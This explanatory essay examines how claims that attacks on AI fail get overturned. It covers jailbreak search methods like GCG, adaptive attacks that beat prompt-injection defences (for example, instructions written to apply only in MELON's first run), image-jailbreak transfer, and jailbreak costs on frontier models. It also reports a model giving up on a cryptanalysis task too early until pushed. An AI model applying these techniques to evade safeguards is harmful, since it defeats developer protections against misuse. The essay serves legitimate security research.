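# How claims that an AI attack is infeasible get overturned, and what that means for risk assessment

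## What it means to say that an attack does not work

In security research, a negative finding is a report that an attack failed, that a search for one found nothing, or that an attack had no measurable effect. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had a fairly good negative finding in its favor, because it had survived two years of expert review in a standards competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a post from the AI company's in-house attack team, described an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had developed the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after publication,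 according to The Hacker News (2026).

People act on findings like the one about HAWK. Developers cite failed attacks when they release models, and a government may take no action on a danger because a trial found no sign of it. Later work has overturned several such findings about AI, some within weeks, while others have stood, so we should be exact about what a failed attack shows.

HAWK's reviewers did not necessarily make a mistake. A claim that a system is safe against a class of attacks means that every attack in the class fails. A search tests only some of them. One successful attack disproves the claim, but if every tested attack fails, the untested ones might still work. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) builds a theory of software security on this asymmetry, treating security as a universal claim and testing as support only for statements about observed runs. One of its examples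 is Suricata, an open-source program that monitors networks for intruders. Automated tests had run on it intensively for years when a person reading the code found a one-line division by zero that could crash it.

Böhme goes further and says we must assume that any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. That does not follow from the asymmetry alone, since the attacks nobody tried might also fail. A long but failed search by capable people should lower our estimate of the probability that an attack exists. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much.

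### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model. The assistant can look up account records, and the bank has trained it never to give out another customer's home address. Before launch, the bank hires two testers, who spend two weeks sending 2,000 messages meant to trick the assistant, twenty for each of 100 dummy customers. They get no address, and the bank announces that the attack does not work.

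Suppose two people send an AI assistant 2,000 messages to try to extract an address, get nothing, and report that the attack does not work. They could mean that no message will ever extract an address, that their own search found no message that does, or that any attack would cost more than an address is worth. If the assistant has been running for a year, they could also mean that nobody has seen a thief do it. These are different claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

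Suppose a student writes a program that sends endless variations of a message, and about one message in 40,000 produces an address. At five cents a message, each address costs about $2,000, and a thief could sell it for $20. The claim that the attack is impossible is now false. The testers' report is still true; at those odds, 2,000 messages produce no address about 95 times in 100. The attack would still lose money, and there is still no theft in the logs. If a better method later cuts the cost to $2, the claim about cost becomes false too, even if nobody has used the attack. Suppose instead that the cost stays at $2,000, but the logs contain one theft by a man who was hunting for a former partner and would have paid far more. Then the claim that nobody has used the attack is false, but the claim about cost remains true of ordinary thieves.

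The testers' claim is the hardest to overturn because it only reports what happened, but it can still be wrong. If a program graded the replies and missed an address that the assistant had spelled out in an odd format, then one of the 2,000 messages worked. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse version of this problem. Researchers now commonly use a language model as the grader, and a strong attack may fool both the grader and the target, so that it is recorded as a failure.

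If an attack is impossible, the other three claims also hold, but none of them implies impossibility. Impossibility is also the hardest claim to support, because it requires a proof, and a proof applies to a model of the system under stated assumptions. Böhme's strongest example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code and for which a team wrote 200,000 lines of proof. The proof showed, among other things, that secrets could not leak between programs. Four years later, that guarantee was broken by Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes. Spectre succeeded because the proof's model of the machine left out timing, not because of a flaw in the proof.

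Even this much is rare in machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on the field's vocabulary, states that the widely used algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, meaning proofs that hold however much computing the attacker has. It also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of producing a behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it. The bank could get much closer to a real impossibility by giving the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's record, so that there is no other customer's address to extract. That guarantee would come from ordinary access controls rather than the model's training.

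Claims about how much effort or money an attack takes are more modest and often more useful. Vassilev and colleagues defend testing before release because it can close off enough routes that an attack would take more effort than most would-be attackers will make, whether or not an attack exists. Sometimes a market price gives an estimate. Böhme cites brokers who, since 2019, have offered a steady $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete method of taking over an Android phone or an iPhone. Offers at that price imply that phones can be broken into, but also that most people's phones are safe from most would-be attackers.

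The claim that nobody has seen an attack in use is the weakest guide to what an attacker could do. Security, in Böhme's phrase, is "a function of incentive": a system that nobody has reason to attack looks exactly like a system that nobody can break, until the reason turns up. (The security researcher Cormac Herley presses the opposite worry, that no observation could ever refute a claim that a system is insecure.)

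### The conditions attached to a claim

Each of the bank's claims implicitly applies only under certain conditions. A threat model states those conditions: the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, and resources. The bank's testers wanted an address, could use only the chat window, knew nothing about how the bank had set up the assistant, and had two weeks.

The testers had black-box access, which means that they could send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also includes the model's parameters and internal calculations. Few real attackers have it, but as Vassilev and colleagues explain, researchers assume it to test against the worst case. Some attackers have access between these two levels. They may know a model's design but not its parameters, or may see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. If the bank built its assistant on an open-weight model, one whose parameters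 anyone can download and change, then an attacker who works out which model it is has most of what white-box access provides, and the testers assumed too weak an attacker from the start.

With language models, the class of attacks A tends to have no boundary. Rando and colleagues contrast this with older research on image classifiers, where a typical rule let the attacker shift each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. That rule was artificial, but researchers could all test attacks and defenses under it. An attacker on a language model can write anything, and in some threat models can also retrain the model. Rando and colleagues also report that automated methods found worst-case attacks on image classifiers more reliably than people did, but that people still do better on language models. An automated search that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence about a chatbot than about an image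 classifier. Developers also update hosted models without notice, so a negative finding about one applies only to the model as it was when tested, and other researchers may be unable to repeat the test.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack reaches its goal, and the choice between the two matters a great deal. The student's program succeeds on 0.0025% of messages. Let it send 40,000 messages about each customer and it succeeds on about 63% of customers. Both figures describe one attack on one assistant. If each try has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of K tries works is

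1 − (1 − p)^K

and this climbs quickly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a published comparison in which one method got a single try per request and its rival got 392. A method that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with a probability of 98%. They then took 160 forbidden requests from an earlier evaluation, which had reported that a single plain request succeeded 31% of the time on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat model. Repeating each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the replies more random, brought success on 83% of them. They had used no jailbreak, that is, no input crafted to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. They had only asked again.

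The number of attempts is one part of the search budget, which also includes the computing, money and skill used to look for an attack. The budget seems to be most of what changed for HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, observes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and came from applying well-known tools much more thoroughly than anyone had before. Even within those 60 hours, the search nearly missed the attack. Two copies of the model were exploring the key idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible before the other worked out how to use it.

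Skill matters most when the defence is new. If the bank adds a filter that blocks any reply containing a street address, and the testers resend their 2,000 old messages, they will learn very little, because nobody wrote those messages with a filter in mind. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Here it might steer the assistant into giving the address in a form that the filter does not recognise. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not what resources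 that would take. Their results are therefore much more relevant to the bank's first claim than to its third.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The thief in the bank example attacks an AI system, while the HAWK attack was carried out with an AI system on a target that contains no AI. A draft guideline that NIST opened for comment until January 2026 makes the same distinction, with one part on securing AI systems and another on thwarting attacks that AI enables. Five of the seven cases that follow concern attacks on AI systems: on chatbot safeguards, on image classifiers, on models whose developers tried to remove dangerous knowledge, on watermarks and on training data. The other two concern the use of AI for hacking and for biological weapons.

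The same logic applies to claims about AI models, though the class A changes. "This model cannot help an attacker do X" is a claim about every way of using the model, with every tool, every phrasing and any amount of further training. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and weak elicitation can produce a negative finding just as easily as a weak model can. The second result in the same Anthropic post is an example. Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to improve the known attacks on shortened versions of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The model reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher replied, in effect, that models stop working on this problem too soon and need pushing. After about another week of work and a handful of similar nudges, the same model had found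 an attack on a 7-round version of AES that runs 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

### Grades of reversal

Later evidence can do five grades of damage to a negative finding. A finding is *refuted as stated* when an attack succeeds under the conditions the claim specified. For example, an attack running on a laptop completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant cryptography, in an hour. A finding is *narrowed* when it survives only with extra conditions, as the seL4 proof does for attackers who cannot measure timing. An attack can also turn out to be *less work than believed*. Cryptographers had estimated that recovering a key for HAWK-256, the small version of the scheme, would take about 2^64 steps, but the new attack needs about 2^38, some 67 million times fewer.

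Some findings are *still contested*, often because the two sides count different things as success. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to break the company's ban on political uses more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten test requests behind that figure and judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. Whether the safeguard failed depends on who is right about the seven. A finding has *held* if serious attempts to overturn it have failed so far. The full AES cipher, a standard since 2001, is one of the best examples. The new attack reaches only 7 of its 10 rounds, and even that would require the attacker to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages.

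A grade applies to the exact wording of a claim, so the same evidence can lead to different grades for different claims. The HAWK attack shows that the scheme's keys are less secure than its designers stated. It does not refute the claim that nobody can in practice recover one of the larger keys, because the attack still takes exponential time. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's appeal was that it was smaller and faster than its rivals.

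## Chatbot safeguards that withstood weak attacks

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Designers have often attacked their own safeguards and reported that almost none of the attacks succeeded. People who had worked on image classifiers had reason to distrust such results, because for years they had seen similar ones overturned.

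An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The standard way to make one is to follow a gradient. The attacker chooses a loss function L, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, and calculates which way to nudge each pixel to raise L fastest. They take a small step in that direction and repeat:

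x(i+1) = Proj( x(i) + α · sign(∇L(x(i), y)) )

Here x(i) is the picture after i steps, y is the correct label, α is the step size, and Proj brings any pixel that exceeds the permitted limit, such as 8 out of 255 brightness levels, back within it. The procedure is like climbing a hill in fog by feeling the slope underfoot.

### How a defence hides a gradient

A defence can block an attack without making the classifier any harder to fool. Some attacks use the classifier's gradient to decide how to change an input, and they stop making progress if the defence flattens that gradient. An attacker who finds another method can still fool the classifier as easily as before.

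Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without proof, that their defences resisted white-box attackers. Seven of the defences relied on spoiling the gradient. Some put a step with no usable gradient in front of the classifier, such as a routine that cleans up the picture. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture through the real routine but calculated the gradient as if the routine did nothing, which works because a cleaned-up picture is nearly the same as the original. Other defences altered each picture at random, so that the gradient pointed in a different direction every time, and the attackers averaged it over many random draws. The rest of the seven put the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient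 shrank to nothing or became enormous. The attackers got around that by rewriting the problem in other variables.

Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partly. The attackers kept to the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen, so the designers' claims for these defences count as refuted as stated. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples. The better of them still classified 47% of the attacked pictures correctly, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its designers' claims. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

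Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of a hidden gradient that anyone could easily check for. These checks test the attacker's search rather than the defence. An attacker who may change every pixel without limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an attack that fails even under those rules is broken. If 100,000 random changes turn up an adversarial example where the gradient method found none, something is wrong with the gradient method.

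Researchers responded to the criticism. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that designers had tried adaptive attacks on almost no defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences.

One of the thirteen defences was designed to hide its gradient. In each layer of the network, it kept only the strongest signals and set the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which signals survive, so the output changes abruptly. The designers reported that a version with adversarial training classified 50.0% of attacked pictures correctly, but their attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tried 400 steps, saw the loss rise and fall without steady progress, and plotted it. The plotted surface was broken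 into pieces, each far too small to show the overall slope. So at each step they averaged the slope over 20,000 small random changes to the picture, which smoothed out the breaks. After 100 of these steps, accuracy was 0.16%. In the 2018 study, accuracy with adversarial training alone was 47% under nearly the same limit on changes, so the extra defence seems to have made the classifier much weaker.

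Another defence looked for pictures whose scores shifted suspiciously when it added noise, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It caught none of the adversarial examples that Tramèr and colleagues built to imitate the scores of an ordinary picture from another class. A different defence used so much randomness that it misclassified unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly, and with a 5% chance of success per try, at least one of sixty tries would succeed about 95% of the time.

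Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen failures out of thirteen should not be read as the failure rate of all image defences. But they picked them before knowing how the attacks would turn out, and the designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked (the remaining team did not reply). Nearly all of the designers had run adaptive attacks themselves, but often they had borrowed an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. The tools for a better attack already existed. However, no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

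### A search that missed known answers

Attacks are harder to find for text than for images because an attacker has to swap whole words instead of making slight changes to pixels. A gradient therefore gives only a rough guide to which word to swap in. By early 2023, people had jailbroken chatbots by hand, often by asking them to play a role, but it was unclear whether an automated search could do the same.

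In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three open models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They tried to make each model produce a chosen piece of toxic text, one to three tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), in the middle of a harmless conversation. The attacker could insert up to 30 tokens, but only on the user's side. The chat software then added a marker to open the assistant's turn, which separated the attacker's tokens from the model's reply. Neither attack was designed to work across that gap.

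ARCA was the better attack. It succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, and up to 61% of the time on LLaMA, a newer model whose developers had made no explicit attempt at safety training. Against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA about 1%.

The attacks succeeded 61% of the time against a model without safety training and 8% of the time against a close relative with it. Safety training could explain the difference, but Carlini and colleagues saw that the attacks could also have been too weak to distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. To find out, they used a positive control, a test case with a known solution.

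Carlini and colleagues built the test cases by brute force. A language model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before it has opened a bracket, the model may close the bracket instead. They fed GPT-2 many different openings, put up to a million different snippets in front of each, and recorded the rare continuations, those with a probability of about one in a million. They then knew that some snippet produced each of these continuations, and tested whether the attacks could find one.

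ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. When an attack misses nearly nine in ten answers that are certain to exist, its failure against Vicuna is only weak evidence that Vicuna can't be attacked, and the 11.1% success rate offers a way to estimate how weak.

Brute force takes a lot of compute, so Carlini and colleagues ran it only on GPT-2. They argued that an attack that fails on an easy model would hardly do better on a hard one, which is plausible given ARCA's 84% and 8%. Still, the control shows only that the attack was bad at finding rare solutions. It does not show that any existed for Vicuna, which might have been robust.

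To check whether safeguards that had withstood text attacks were robust, Carlini and colleagues attacked models that also accept pictures. These models convert a picture into the same kind of internal numbers that words become, and pixels can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient methods work. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time on every such model they tried, including some built on Vicuna. Some internal inputs therefore made the language model misbehave, although possibly no sentence could produce them. Carlini and colleagues declined to infer robustness from the failed text attacks and conjectured that a better one "may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned language model".

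### The better attack arrives

About a month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published an automated attack that got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023).

The attack, called GCG, adds a string of 20 tokens to the end of a request. It searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, since a model that has begun to agree tends to continue. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist 256 promising replacements for each of the 20 positions, picks 512 single replacements at random from those lists, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. Each of these steps had appeared in earlier work. An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost identical, except that it tries replacements at only one position in each round. A full search of 500 rounds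 takes 256,000 runs of the model, far more than a person would type but modest for someone with the right hardware.

The 99% and the earlier 8% measure different things. Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a particular toxic string appeared. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply with the request, which the model can do in many ways. By that looser standard, AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, also succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna. So part of the reversal came from choosing a better goal, and a three-year-old method would have been enough to break Vicuna once someone gave it that goal.

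Zou and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the model had to output an exact harmful string averaging 16 tokens. GCG succeeded on 88% of these strings, AutoPrompt on 25% and GBDA on none. GBDA had also failed in June, so the fairest comparison available is between it and GCG, which both attacked the same model using 20 tokens. Zou and colleagues did not run ARCA. The gap between GCG and AutoPrompt was also wide on Llama 2, Meta's next chat model, where a single string found by GCG worked on 84% of requests not used in the search, against 35% for AutoPrompt.

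Strictly speaking, the June result still stands. ARCA and GBDA did fail against Vicuna, and Carlini and colleagues claimed no more than that. The overturned claim, that safety training protects a chatbot from automated attacks, was one they had refused to make.

Strings built on one model also worked on others, a property called transfer. Zou and colleagues built a few strings on Vicuna and a similar open model, then sent them to commercial chatbots whose parameters they could not see. At least one of the strings worked for 86.6% of requests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Plain requests to the first three had worked 1.8%, 0% and 8.0% of the time.

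Taken alone, the Claude 2 figure is another negative finding, with the same weakness as the June one. Zou and colleagues got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a simple word game that gave key terms new names. One team member also reworded by hand the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, taking at most 30 seconds for each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. This manual work added more than a longer automated search would have, because running GCG for too many rounds made its strings work less well on other models.

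### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Over the next two years, researchers published many defences for language models, but most tested them with methods that image researchers had abandoned, using either a fixed list of known jailbreaks or an unmodified GCG attack. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, whose team included Carlini and Tramèr, judged that the field was doing worse than adversarial machine learning had done a decade earlier. They attacked twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

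Some of the twelve defences guard against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Most guard against prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email. The defences work on four principles.

| Principle | Defences | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success against each |
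| Train the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screen text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | About 90% or more, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Set a trap that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every attempt got past Data Sentinel; up to 95% for MELON |

Every attack follows the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, selects the best attempts and updates the approach. The four families of attack differ in who or what proposes the text. Gradient attacks generate it much as GCG does, and Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable. In reinforcement learning attacks, one language model writes attacks against another and trains on its own successes. The attacking model gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per target. Search attacks keep a pool of candidates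 and use one language model to write variations on the promising ones and another to grade them from 1 to 10. In the last family, people write the attacks, and more than 500 of them entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The failures tend to have simple causes. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model working on that request. The successful attacks presented the malicious step as necessary for completing the request, so repeating it did not stop them. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's, and flags an attack if the model takes the same actions both times. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without being told that it was in use. An attacker who had read about MELON could write instructions that applied only in the first run, which raised the success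 rate to 95%.

Data Sentinel most resembles the 2020 cases. Its designers had trained it against adaptive attacks, tested it against some, and reported that it missed almost nothing. It asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, on the theory that malicious text will keep the model from repeating the word. The reinforcement learning attack found text that redefined the task without stopping the model from repeating the word.

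Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to confirm that they hadn't just fooled an automatic grader. As a group, the human participants succeeded in every scenario of the competition, but individual results were closer to those of the search attack. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the best individual who tried them all in 75%. The two other people who tried them all did worse than the search.

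### Whether the attacker was too strong

Nasr and colleagues set out to learn only whether the defences could be broken. One might object that real attackers have limited money and patience, so a defence that falls only to an attacker with unlimited computing is good enough for practical use. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers customarily assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, so that a good result reflects the defence and not a lack of effort by the testers. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computing needed to break it, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computing than anyone has, whereas an attacker can rent a cluster of processors for a day.

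This reply does not fully meet the objection. A bank may reasonably want to know whether an attack costs $2 or $2,000, even if both are far below the cost of breaking a cipher. The detailed results give a better answer. The search attacks were far from unlimited, with at most 800 queries each to the target. Where they succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. An attacker could send that many queries to most public chatbots.

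The objection is stronger on a few points. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with an added defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise these figures, which seems likely but is still a prediction. The search also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not have. The reinforcement learning attacks used a private model with no safety training, which few criminals are likely to have.

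Participants in the competition faced the same task with and without each defence, so the results also show how each defence changed the effort an attack takes. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded when there was no defence and 0.4% when MELON was on, a drop from one in nine to about one in 250. MELON does not make prompt injection impossible, but a drop of that size could be worth having if the bank's system locked out anyone who sent a few suspicious messages. Other defences did not help as much. With Spotlighting on, the success rate against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%.

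A defence can also look strong because it blocks legitimate work along with attacks. On a standard set of office tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% with no defence and 39% with PIGuard, the detector that best resisted attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the model's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not succeed against them in most scenarios.

### What layered safeguards cost to break

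The large developers combine several defences. They train the model to refuse, have other models monitor the conversation, look for new jailbreaks and fix them, and sometimes ban users. The best evidence on whether these defences help comes from people who attack them professionally.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing by a government body that works with the leading developers. In every system they tested, its testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so a claim that no attack existed would have been false for all of them. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

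The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, roughly forty times as long. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well. The Institute attributes the longer time to the second system's extra layers of safeguards and expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours.

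Some of the fortyfold difference reflects work that other people had already done. The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, while the second system required a new one, which took 7 hours. If someone publishes that jailbreak and the developer is slow to fix it, breaking the second system could also take minutes.

The improvement is also not general. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and the Institute's testers often found the same model much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Open-weight models had improved least, since anyone who downloads one can switch off the monitors and cheaply train away the refusals. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, so the difference appears to come from how much effort a developer puts into its safeguards.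 *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a similar spread, with some providers' latest models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others' about five hours.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak on chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000.

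That is a more useful negative finding than most of those from 2023 to 2025, because it specifies a budget and the same tests broke two other models. Those two serve as a rough positive control, showing that the search could find jailbreaks when they were cheap. The finding tells us little about what an attacker with $50,000 would find. In June, a month before FAR.AI's results, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, had already reported news of a jailbreak of one of the two models that held. The reports can both be right, because the earlier jailbreak may have worked only on some requests, it may have concerned a subject with weaker safeguards than biology, or the developer may have fixed the flaw within the month.

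The $14,000 also matters less than it seems, because an attacker can choose which model to use. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack and finds Fable 5 too expensive can spend $300 on Gemini or Grok instead. Fable 5's stronger safeguards hinder that attacker only to the extent that Gemini and Grok are worse at helping with the attack.

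## Image attacks said not to carry over between models

The image attacks that Carlini and colleagues ran on chatbots in 2023 needed the model's parameters, which the developers of most leading models keep private. To attack a closed model this way, someone has to develop the image on an open-weight model and rely on it also working on the closed one.

A vision-language model (VLM), which accepts pictures as well as text, usually has three parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts those lists into the format the language model receives words in. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the user's text. Developers choose different encoders, and two projectors of the same design can produce quite different numbers for the same picture if their training started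 from different random values.

In mid-2024, researchers had good reason to expect image attacks to transfer between models. Altered images made to fool one image classifier had been fooling others for years, and text strings developed on open chatbots had worked on GPT-4. If image attacks on chatbots also transferred, one person with a downloaded model could make a single image that anyone could use to bypass the safeguards of closed models. Otherwise, keeping a model's parameters private would give its developer real protection against this kind of attack.

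### More than forty models, almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (July 2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues reported a long search for an image that would jailbreak models other than those it was made to attack. They used more than 40 open vision-language models, most from the Prismatic family, and built 18 of these themselves to include newer language models. In each search, they used pairs of harmful requests and helpful replies, and adjusted the pixels of one image over 50,000 steps to make the attacked model as likely as possible to give those replies. They then showed the finished image to other models with requests not used in the search, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and how useful the replies were.

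Researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image broke the model it was built on in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not that model's language model had been safety-trained. None of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Attackers had often improved transfer by building on several models at once, so the researchers also built three images against groups of eight. Each image broke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Oddly, breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one.

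The team then tested cases where transfer should be easier. Four of the models started from the same encoder, language model and projector and trained on overlapping data. An image built on the first raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, where an ordinary image scored about 30%. Images did not transfer at all between two models that differed only in whether the developers had first trained the projector by itself. But an image built on eight near-copies of a target scored nearly the maximum on that target, except when the target was the one with the separately trained projector.

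The near-copies serve roughly as a positive control. The search produced a transferable image when the target was almost the same as the models used in the search, so a simple bug is an unlikely explanation for the failures elsewhere. This does not show that the search would have found an image that transfers between unlike models, if one existed. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that "we do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". They had lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches and thought that a different one might have changed the result. But they also suggested that VLMs may resist this kind of attack better than image classifiers or text-only models do, which later work called into question.

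Niu and colleagues had earlier reported images that transferred between models. Schaeffer and colleagues could not say for certain why their own results differed, but they found several problems with the earlier measurements. Niu's team had counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense. They had also not reported how often the models complied without the image. When Schaeffer's team sent one of the showcased requests to the same model without an image, they got almost the same harmful answer.

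In October 2024, *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* reported a second negative finding. It studied Chameleon, a family of models that learn from images and text together instead of attaching an image encoder to a finished language model. Jailbreak images did not transfer between these models either, and the paper called transfer an open problem.

### Why a picture might behave unlike text

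Schaeffer and colleagues conjectured that image attacks fail to carry over because the attacker has so many images to choose from. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens has roughly 10^100 possible strings, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^2,000,000 possible versions. On this view, a search can always find an image that exploits peculiarities of the models being attacked, even eight at once, without finding a weakness that other models share. If so, adding more models to the group would help very little, and attackers would do better to restrict which images the search may consider.

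In October 2025, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks on a model's input data, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks on its internal representations, the numbers it converts that data into. They claim that data attacks can transfer between models, but that representation attacks transfer only if the two models arrange their internal numbers similarly.

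They prove a simple version. Suppose a model computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the input x into a list of H numbers and w says how much weight each number gets. A second model computes the same function with its internal numbers rotated by a matrix Q, so that its list is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw. The two rotations cancel, and the models give identical answers to every input, including every maliciously altered one. A data attack therefore does exactly as much damage to both. Now let the attacker add a change δ directly to the internal numbers. The first model's output moves by w · δ, but the second model's moves by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation, the second movement is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way. For the most damaging δ of a given size, its average size is about

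√(2 / πH)

of the first. If H is 4,096, that comes to a little over 1%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that for a language model with a projector attached, only text really counts as data, even though a picture is an input too. The picture reaches the language model as a disturbance to its internal numbers, in a form that depends on the projector. They compared vision-language models and found that no two represented the same pictures similarly just after the projector. When they bypassed the encoder and the projector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model, the attacks transferred. Text attacks on Prismatic models, the family on which image attacks had failed to transfer, also transferred, though unevenly. Strings built on two of the models succeeded from 0% to 100% of the time on 14 others.

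Experiments on text-only language models fit the same explanation. The team optimised a prefix of 80 lists of numbers instead of words. The prefix mostly failed on independently developed models, whose internal numbers had a cosine similarity below 0.05 (1 would mean they point in the same direction). It transferred well among 13 versions of one Llama model, where the similarity was above 0.9.

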